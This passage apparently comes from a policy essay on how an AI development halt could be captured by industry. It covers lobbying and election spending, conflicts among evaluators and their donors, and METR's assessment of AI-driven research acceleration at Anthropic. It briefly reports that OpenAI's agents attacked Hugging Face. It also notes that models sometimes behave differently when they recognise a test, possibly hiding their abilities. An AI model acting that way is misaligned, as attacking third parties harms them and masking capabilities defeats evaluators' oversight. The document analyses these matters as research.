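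The counts have several weaknesses. The researchers showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have affected their answers. They chose interviewees partly through referrals and did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also held the interviews in January and February 2024, before the United States had any general-purpose AI rules to enforce. Agreement in 15 of 17 interviews is strong, but the interviewees may have read the same news and talked to the same people. None of them could say what a particular rule would have looked like without the lobbying.

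In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that enable capture, in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then labelled 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

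The choice of articles had a large effect on the totals. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and its overseers, appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. Labelling was also difficult. Two people read each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35. They settled the disagreements through discussion, which doesn't show that another team would have chosen the same labels.

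The list is also broad enough to include "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", which a company can do without changing any rule. Few of the 249 instances would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture, and Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. News coding also misses what journalists don't discover, which probably includes most private conversations about how to score a test. The 3% figure for Reuters is therefore poor evidence that lobbying is rare. The list is more useful to investigators deciding what to look for.

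The third study examined documents that officials actually received. American agencies usually invite written comments from the public when they consider a rule. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the extraction against comments they had labelled by hand.

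Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than every other group except individuals, although there was reason to expect them to swamp officials with technical material. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited far more legal and government sources than individual firms did, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to their associations. Citing one's own work was common in every type of organisation, but 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of it.

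This is good evidence against the idea that companies dominate public comments by citing more studies. It is weaker evidence about a halt, because the business category covers firms of all kinds, and a lab that described its own unpublished tests without citing a source would appear to have supplied no evidence. In the hypothetical case, the lab's results from 500 tasks could decide the vote without adding to the count. Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether the comments changed any decision. They cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

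### Lobbying and election money

In their quarterly disclosures to Congress for July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million in federal lobbying expenses, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record. They add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog Project On Government Oversight gave a combined total of $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a definition from the tax code, while the other two companies used the one in the lobbying law.

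Anthropic spent $5.64 million on lobbying in the first nine months of the year, including $3.53 million in the first half. OpenAI spent $3.75 million, including $2.22 million in the first half. Anthropic registered to lobby only in 2023, and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that it spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. Its quarterly spending is now close to that of much larger companies. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million a quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million. These sums are still small compared with the billions that the companies could lose from a halt.

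The filings list topics as well as amounts. Anthropic's, for example, includes Trump's order renaming AI as "superintelligence". But they don't show which side a company took or whether it got the outcome it wanted, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

Election spending is much larger. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) examined Federal Election Commission records. The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. It favours a single national framework for AI over a patchwork of state rules. An affiliated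 committee, Think Big, spent more than $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had backed AI regulation and who lost his race for Congress.

Another committee, Public First Action, supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. It raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. By late October, groups that wanted looser AI rules had spent about $36 million and groups that wanted tighter oversight about $25.6 million, according to UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections* (2026). These figures don't support the director of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group, who told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

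It's unclear what the money bought. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which summarises reporting by WIRED and other outlets, says that most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost in November. The committee gave most of its money to candidates who were already likely to win, so their victories are weak evidence of its influence. The defeats are weak evidence against it, because several of the losers were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. Transformer had argued a year earlier that there was little evidence that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, had swung elections.

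Election money could still matter without changing any result, because a legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide to leave AI regulation alone. Legislators would word the threshold and set the panel's budget, and they could amend the law after an unwelcome finding. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that Leading the Future was backing Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as part of an investment in legislators who had shown leadership on AI.

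### Companies that gain when a rival stops

A lab can benefit greatly from a halt that sets back another lab. Suppose the leading lab reaches a certain threshold six months before its closest competitor, and the government then pauses all development beyond that threshold for six months. The competitor can keep working during the pause and catch up by the time it ends. If the halt applies only to the leader's system, the competitor may also win some of the leader's customers. The competitor therefore gains most from a strict finding now and a looser threshold by the time its own system is ready.

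This competitor could try to influence the same six points as the leader, but in the opposite direction. It could ask legislators to keep the threshold at 50%, propose a scoring rule that counts clarified tasks as successes, and send the panel evidence that the leader's system is more capable than the leader admits. Some of that evidence might be correct and available nowhere else.

Incumbents have a different interest in regulation. They can profit from a rule that costs them money if it costs their competitors more, which the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called *raising rivals' costs* in a 1983 article. Suppose a testing requirement costs every developer $2 million a month. This is 20 cents per subscriber for a large lab with ten million subscribers, but $2 per subscriber for a small lab with one million, which has to raise its price. If the market price then rises by $1,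 the large lab earns an extra 80 cents on each subscription it keeps. It profits overall unless the higher price drives away too many customers.

The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study described a version of this strategy, in which large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them while their own costs hardly change. But only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were sceptical. One said that developers were not yet trying to keep out competitors because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is weaker now, since by October 2025 Anthropic was projecting annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion for the following year, according to Transformer. The other, an economist, made a stronger objection, that regulatory barriers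 hardly matter when a training run costs billions. In the example, testing costs $24 million a year, or 2.4% of a single $1 billion training run, so it would not deter a company that could afford to compete at the frontier. It might deter a smaller company if the rule covered weaker models.

A desire to raise rivals' costs explains support for licences, audits and mandatory tests better than it explains support for a halt. Those rules burden small companies most, whereas a capability threshold first stops the developer with the most capable system. An industry leader could therefore sincerely favour expensive testing rules while fighting hard against a low halt threshold.

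Some groups outside the AI industry also have an interest in a halt. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI may threaten the income of established groups in education, healthcare, finance, law and the media, and that groups other than AI companies might try to influence a regulator. The Recording Industry Association of America, for example, spent $1.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, partly on the use of AI in creative works. Such a group might welcome a halt even if the system had not crossed a dangerous threshold.

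### Whether safety warnings serve the labs that give them

The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of this kind in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to support the same politicians. The two groups didn't need to cooperate. In a dispute over a halt, people who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists and a trailing lab would be a bootlegger, though a lab whose managers believe their own warnings could be both.

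In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech about how little developers understand the systems they build. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were damaging startups. Anthropic's large donations to Public First Action, about $40 million to help elect people who favour more regulation, are consistent with this accusation, but equally consistent with a sincere belief that AI is dangerous.

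The usual reply is that companies which warn about AI also lobby against binding rules. AI companies tried and failed to persuade Congress to prohibit states from regulating AI. Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and a congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. Brockman's donations went to the committee that campaigned against Bores. According to Senator Cynthia Lummis, he also agreed with her on a bill that would protect AI companies from some lawsuits. Labs would be unlikely to act this way if they issued warnings mainly to obtain strict regulation.

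The reply is strong against the claim that the whole industry uses fear to obtain regulation. It is weaker when applied to Anthropic, which has spent heavily on the other side. A better test would be whether a lab supports rules that would restrict its own best model as well as its competitors' models. Officials stopped Anthropic's model in June 2026, and the White House reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, so general alarm can hurt a leading lab. That doesn't establish what Anthropic intended, because companies sometimes misjudge the effects of a strategy.

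Accusations of capture can also serve commercial interests. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some accusations from companies and investors, including statements by Andreessen and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. An investor whose companies would have to pay for safety tests has a reason to describe those tests as a trick by incumbents. An expert panel should therefore check both a competitor's warning and the leading lab's reassurance against tests that neither company controls.

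## The small pool of experts, its donors and the revolving door

Tests that no company controls still need people to design them and interpret the results, and AI companies employ most of the people who can do this. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Von Knebel argues that almost all of the expertise a government would need to regulate frontier AI is inside the companies it would regulate. Governments struggle to hire these specialists because the companies pay more.

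### How small the pool is

Freedman's estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide probably overstates the number of independent opinions, because some of the organisations share people. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups, and found the same names recurring on boards and in other roles. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. Experts in the pool also have different skills, so someone who tests models for knowledge of dangerous biology may have little to say about whether a system can improve its own code.

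The pool of experts shrinks quickly if a government excludes people with ties to the industry. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 people outside the labs could judge whether a system can do AI research unaided. Half recently worked for a lab, half of the remainder own AI shares, and half of those left need a lab's permission to do their research. That leaves 50 people with none of these ties. They are more than enough for a panel of seven, but they probably also have the least recent experience of frontier models.

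Older agencies lose staff to better pay too. According to *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018), an American patent examiner typically earns about $75,000 to $104,000 a year after two years in the job, at 2024 rates. A former examiner can expect $100,000 or more as a patent agent in most large cities, or a starting salary of up to $160,000 with a law degree. For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used profiles on a professional networking site to trace the careers of about 34,000 current and former bank regulators. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and better-educated staff tended to leave sooner. A government AI institute probably finds it even harder to keep staff, since labs can pay in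 shares as well as salary.

People move in both directions between labs and the groups that check them. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, while Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety official, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Page Hedley, who co-founded and runs the evaluator Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These few cases don't show how common such moves are, but in a field this small, a handful of people can fill much of any panel.

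### Old jobs, shares, future jobs and friends

Working for a lab gives an expert knowledge that outsiders lack, such as which of the lab's internal tests its own staff distrust. It may also leave her with the lab's idea of normal model behaviour, or with a grudge if she resigned in protest. The best evidence on the effects of past employment comes from American securities enforcement. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) checked whether lawyers who joined the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from private law firms were softer or tougher on the companies they prosecuted. They found no systematic difference, though their sample had only 195 lawyer-case pairings.

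An agency can also develop a shared outlook by hiring from only one side. An article in ProMarket, an economics and policy publication, reported that as of January 2020 none of the upper or middle managers in the SEC's enforcement division had worked for the plaintiffs' bar, the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders. The article suggests this may be a case of cultural capture. An AI institute that recruited only former lab staff could develop a similarly shared outlook, even if none of them wanted to favour a lab.

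It is often hard to tell whether an official's views come from a past job. Von Knebel's examples of capture include the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. A former lawyer for the telecoms company Verizon led the commission that repealed them. But governments often appoint people because of views they already hold, so he might have opposed the rules even if he had never worked for Verizon.

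Shares create a more direct conflict of interest. If a former employee holds $3 million of a lab's shares and a halt would lower their value by 10%, voting for the halt could cost her $300,000. She may be unable to sell beforehand, because a private company can restrict when its shareholders sell. Promising the shares to charity would remove her personal gain, but she might still want the charity to receive as much as possible.

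An expert's prospects of a job at a lab depend on what the lab thinks of her. An accurate, critical report might impress the lab's managers or annoy them, so hoping for a job could make her either tougher or softer. Nobody at the lab has to mention a job for this to affect her. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or just a social norm against upsetting a likely employer, would produce the same pattern of decisions as an explicit deal.

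An expert's friends and relatives can create a conflict of interest, partly because a finding could hurt them. Even an expert who has sold all her shares in a lab may have friends or relatives whose savings depend on it. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Christiano. METR, which investigated the incident, told Curi that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had concluded, but anyone assessing the conflict would also want to know when discussions about the seat began. An investigator can sell shares before starting work, but the usual options for a conflict through marriage are to disclose it or to choose another investigator.

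### Leniency or toughness

Economists have two rival accounts of how the revolving door affects officials. In the leniency account, an official goes easy on companies that might hire her. In the toughness account, she works harder and enforces the rules more strictly to develop her skills and show them to employers. Which account applies depends on why companies hire former officials, as deHaan and colleagues explain. Companies that want influence with the official's old colleagues will prefer someone who stayed friendly, while those that want expertise will prefer someone who was good at the job.

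Lucca and colleagues raise another possibility, "regulatory schooling", in which officials may favour complicated rules because knowing those rules makes them more valuable to industry later. Evaluators could similarly prefer elaborate tests that only a few people know how to run. That would bias their choice of method without necessarily favouring a lab or a halt to AI development.

deHaan and colleagues tested the two accounts on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of misleading accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms, which often defend companies against the SEC. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, by whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and by whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally. Lawyers who left for law firms had won larger damages in cases where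 there were damages, but did not differ on the other two measures.

The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms specialising in SEC cases. Compared with joining a firm of median specialisation, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. This supports the toughness account, since specialist firms have the most use for enforcement skill. Lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of leniency, but only on some measures.

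The study covers only cases that the SEC chose to bring, so it would miss a lawyer who did a future employer a favour by dropping an investigation. The researchers tried to address this by looking at cases with heavy media coverage, which the SEC could hardly have ignored. They reasoned that lawyers who wanted to be lenient in those cases would have to show it in the charges. They found no difference, but the check is indirect.

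Lucca and colleagues looked at flows of staff instead of individual decisions. They found that more regulators left for the private sector at times and in states where their agencies took more severe action against banks. If regulators earned jobs by being lenient, fewer of them should have left when enforcement was strict. However, strict enforcement may make banks want more people who understand the rules, and a pattern across whole agencies can hide favours by particular examiners. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out distortions at the level of individual examiners.

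Patent examiners provide the strongest evidence for leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. They describe an examiner's decision with a simple equation:

*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

Here *y* is how much patent protection the examiner grants a firm, and *x* is how much she wants to work there. The other two terms, *η* and *ε*, add up to the protection she thinks the firm deserves. *η* is the part that may be connected to her wish to work there, and *ε* is the part that is not. If *θ* is above zero, wanting the job makes her more generous. But an examiner who admires a firm's work might both approve its applications and want to join it, so her record would look lenient even if *θ* were zero.

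Tabakovic and Wollmann first compared each examiner's treatment of the firm that later hired her with her treatment of other firms. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. They couldn't have achieved this by picking easy applications, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality. The researchers then ran several further checks:

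- **Nearby firms.** An examiner who ended up in a particular ZIP code had probably considered other firms there. Excluding the firm that hired her, grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for firms in that ZIP code.
- **Hiring conditions.** Law firms hired about three times as many examiners in strong years such as 2005 as in weak years such as 2009. The extra generosity was smaller when few firms were hiring.
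- **Old universities.** Examiners who later left tended to take jobs near where they had studied, and had granted more patents to firms in that area. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.
- **Patent quality.** Patents granted to a future employer later received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that weaker applications had got through.

Admiration for one firm could explain the first comparison, but it doesn't easily explain why an examiner was more generous when jobs were plentiful, or towards firms across a whole neighbourhood. Each check has weaknesses, but together they are good evidence that the prospect of a job changed examiners' decisions.

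*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found something similar outside government, among credit rating analysts who left for companies they had rated. Before they moved, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, judged against other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The study found no sign that they inflated ratings of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings.

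Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found evidence for both accounts among the same analysts. She studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of securitised debt, issued between 2000 and 2009. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to be hired by a prestigious investment bank. Each standard deviation improvement in their prospects of such a job also seemed to make analysts 38% to 44% more accurate. But analysts who were optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, though optimism did not improve their chances overall.

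Timing may matter too. According to a ProMarket article on Kempf's data, analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities got worse in their last year at Moody's. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Cohen of members of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms and broadcasting regulator. Members who later took industry jobs voted for the industry more often in their final year. The commission, with a few members voting on public questions, resembles a halt panel more closely than the patent office does.

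Most of these results, though not all, can be reconciled if employers in general reward skill while a particular employer also rewards leniency towards itself. Joseph Kalmenovitz argued at a 2023 conference that regulators treat companies more leniently to protect their own chances of a better-paid private job, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023). Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on the SEC inconclusive, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes that opinions of the revolving door vary with the agency.

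### Which results apply to a halt finding

SEC lawyers mostly joined law firms, not the companies they had prosecuted. A lawyer's toughness at the SEC did not hurt those firms and might even have brought them clients. A halt finding, however, would hurt the lab that might later hire the expert. This is closer to the situation of analysts who rated their future employers, and those analysts were lenient. The evidence that toughness helped SEC lawyers' careers may therefore apply poorly to an expert who hopes to work for the lab she is assessing.

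There are also very few frontier labs, so an AI expert who angered two of them might lose access to a large share of the best-paid jobs in her field, although a commercial rival might value her more for it. A credit analyst with a general reputation for accuracy could take it to any of a number of banks.

Publicity gives an expert judging frontier AI more reason to be careful than a patent examiner has, at least if her mistakes would eventually come to light. Patent examiners decide large numbers of obscure cases, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe their supervisors' approval as mostly a rubber stamp. A finding that an AI system had crossed a dangerous threshold would be front-page news, and other specialists would look for mistakes in it. At Moody's, a separate team later corrected the ratings, and actual losses on the debt provided another check. But if an AI system were halted, nobody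 would find out what it would have done, so a false alarm might never come to light. A missed crossing might be discovered only after it had caused harm.

The statistical methods don't carry over to expert judgments of AI capability. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect a difference of 8.5 percentage points because they had a million decisions to compare, but nobody could detect a bias of that size in one finding by one panel. Evaluators' decisions about what to examine would be as hard to check as the cases the SEC never brought, because an expert who decides not to run a worrying test produces no false result for others to find.

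A small lean matters a great deal if every member of a panel shares it. Suppose a system has crossed the threshold, and each of seven members independently has a 60% chance of voting for a halt. A majority will then vote for one about 71% of the time. If one member's chance falls by 8.5 percentage points, the panel's falls to about 69%. If all seven members' chances fall by that much, the panel's falls to about 53%. AI experts may lean by more or less than patent examiners, or not at all. But a tie to the lab is a much bigger problem when the whole pool shares it than when one member has it, and shared ties are more likely in a small pool.

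### Donors with AI shares and donors who fear AI

Evaluators also depend on the people who fund them. Bak-Coleman wrote his article on November 28, 2026, after the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter urging labs to rely on "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. He mapped the staff and funding ties among AI companies, evaluators and charities linked to *effective altruism*. This movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of its supporters consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. He says billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and staff move freely among all of these.

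Bak-Coleman gives Hedley as one example. Besides advising OpenAI, Hedley was a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre that has received effective altruism money, and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to the movement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges exceptions among the forum's members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. He also says that the map is not exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to make it.

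Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and "Cleaner Futures" as the evaluator. He expects critics to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold their shares. He answers that he is concerned more with the structure, and whether the public would trust it, than with anyone's intentions.

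The map is useful as evidence about public trust because readers can follow the connections and decide how much they matter. It is much weaker evidence of bias, because most organisations in a small field will have staff or donors in common whether or not a donor has ever influenced a finding, and Bak-Coleman did not examine the findings. Facts about individuals also matter more to bias than he allows. A former employee who has sold all her shares no longer loses money from a halt. Moving the shares into a charitable vehicle removes less of the conflict of interest, since the charity will have less to give away if they fall in value.

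The connections could bias an evaluator in two opposite directions. Suppose a charity holds $1 billion of a lab's shares and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. A halt that lowered the lab's value by 10% would cost the charity $100 million, as much as twenty years of grants to the evaluator. The evaluator's staff own none of the shares, but the charity's grants pay their salaries, so they might hesitate to publish a finding that would damage their funder, which would make missed crossings more likely. The pressure would be weaker if the evaluator had several funders, or if the charity had already sold its stake.

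The same charity may fund evaluators because its donors think AI could cause a catastrophe. It would then tend to choose applicants who take that danger seriously, and they would hire people who agree with them. An evaluator that kept reporting that new models were harmless might find it harder to justify its next grant, since donors fund work on problems they believe exist. This would make false alarms more likely, even if no donor asked for one.

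One could distinguish these pressures by comparing an evaluator's findings about several labs. An evaluator influenced by a donor's shares in one lab would judge that lab more gently than its competitors on similar evidence. If the influence were a general belief that AI is dangerous, the evaluator would judge all the labs more severely than an evaluator with different funders would. Both pressures could operate at once, and they might partly cancel out. It would be unwise to rely on this, because nobody has measured either one, and a donor can sell shares without becoming less worried about AI.

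### Political attacks on evaluators

Critics have accused evaluators of opposite biases. Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics had also attacked some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism. The first criticism suggests that evaluators will be too lenient, and the second that an ideological fear of AI will make them too severe.

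METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs. This is a good answer to the charge that labs pay for its findings, but it doesn't address donors who own shares in labs or staff who used to work for them. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. They may well be right about the skills, but the community's small size explains why conflicts of interest are common and doesn't reduce them.

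The critics' alternatives have conflicts too. The White House favours having the industry find ways to police itself, and one official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise. But the companies have a direct interest in their own success, while the current evaluators may have an indirect one. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which would put commercial rivals in charge of the findings. Contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, may have fewer ties to effective altruism, but they have an interest in keeping their clients happy.

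### A financial interest and a prior opinion

Objecting to evaluators because they are effective altruists treats an opinion as if it were a conflict of interest. The two can affect a finding in different ways. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, an expert multiplies her earlier odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the test result would be if the system had crossed the threshold than if it had not:

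odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose the result is eight times as probable if the system has crossed as if it has not. A sceptic who started at 1% should then put the probability of a crossing at about 7.5%, and a worried expert who started at 50% should put it at about 89%. If the law requires a halt above 10%, they will disagree about whether to halt, even though they interpret the test the same way. Now suppose an expert with shares in the lab started at 5%. If she interprets the result honestly, she will end up at about 30%. If her shares lead her to judge the result only twice as probable after a crossing, she will end up at 9.5%, which is too low to require a halt.

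The worried expert's 50% may rest on years of research, and the sceptic can examine her reasons and challenge them. The value of a shareholding, by contrast, is not evidence of what a model can do. Excluding people for their opinions would also be impractical, because almost everyone who knows enough to judge a frontier model has already formed a view of how dangerous such models are. A government that wanted experts without opinions would mostly get people who had never studied the question.

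Opinions can still distort how an expert reads a test. An expert convinced that AI is dangerous may treat a high score as proof that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and a low score as proof that it is hiding its abilities. A sceptic may attribute every high score to the model having seen the answers in training. Either could be right in a given case, since models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. But an expert who would explain away any result is no longer responding to the evidence. A panel could check for this by asking its members, before the tests begin, which results would raise or lower their estimates.

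The distinction between holding an opinion and having a financial interest also fails when an expert's income depends on the opinion. A researcher whose grants depend on donors continuing to fear AI has a financial interest in alarming findings, even if she also sincerely believes them. A consultant whose clients want reassurance has the opposite interest. Knowing that an evaluator is an effective altruist is not enough to show whether she has such an interest. A government would need to know who pays her, what she and her funders own, and whether her income would change if she reached a different conclusion.

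## Dependence on the labs for access, evidence and permission to publish

Even an expert with no shares in a lab and no wish to work there needs the lab's permission to examine an unreleased model. The lab decides whom to invite and on what terms. It supplies the data, makes its staff available for interviews, and may have the right to remove material from the evaluator's report. Afterwards it decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Each of these choices can affect what the evaluator finds or what the public learns, even if everyone is honest.

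The most detailed public example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Experts would have to answer much the same question to make any halt finding about recursive self-improvement.

### Invitation, terms and payment

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, since evaluators who depend on invitations can study only the labs that invite them. Suppose five labs could invite an evaluator, and the two that have crossed a dangerous threshold decline. The evaluator's reports on the other three would be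 accurate and reassuring, and a reader who took them as typical would wrongly conclude that no lab had crossed the threshold. Anthropic, at least, issued its invitation when it had reason to think the answer might be worrying.

Experts have raised concerns that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own outside evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic says its evaluators must be independent, which means they can't hold its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. This requirement removes the most direct financial conflicts, but the company still chooses among the candidates who qualify.

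METR took no payment for the assessment. Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units of text in which labs measure model usage, and METR used most of them for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR has similar terms with other companies. Its *Featured Research* web page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among those that have provided access and tokens.

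Refusing a fee means that a lab can't threaten to withhold one. But METR still depends on access, because no amount of money from elsewhere would have bought the data that Anthropic provided. Without fees, METR can also do only as much work as its donors will pay for. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. That is roughly half a year of one person's work, which is not much for checking the research of an entire frontier lab.

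### Data and interviews

METR got most of what it asked for. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
- figures on training compute and on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms;
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances;
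- the amount of code that staff produced and the company's spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys in which employees estimated how much AI was helping them.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on an agreed range of subjects that excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. As Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore had to analyse measurements that Anthropic had made for much of the assessment.

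Two Anthropic researchers often met with METR's team, collected data for it, ran analyses and commented on its work. METR thought the two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration, and their help probably made the assessment much better. But they also helped METR decide which figures mattered and how to interpret them, which is a clear case of information capture because they worked for the lab under review.

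METR found no significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. If Anthropic had stopped supplying information a few weeks earlier, METR might have published a different conclusion in good faith.

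Interviews and surveys also have problems. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff had reported half that a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR found such answers hard to interpret, and some came from informal polls on the company's messaging system. Employees may also speak less freely if a manager could learn what they said. On October 14, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

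### Twice the earlier pace, give or take

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

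The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On this measure, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

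METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The first explanation affects the estimate because the estimate is the current rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate. If scores now rise by 19 points a year and seemed to rise by 10 a year before, the ratio is 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.5, the ratio falls to 1.4, although nothing about the current models has changed.

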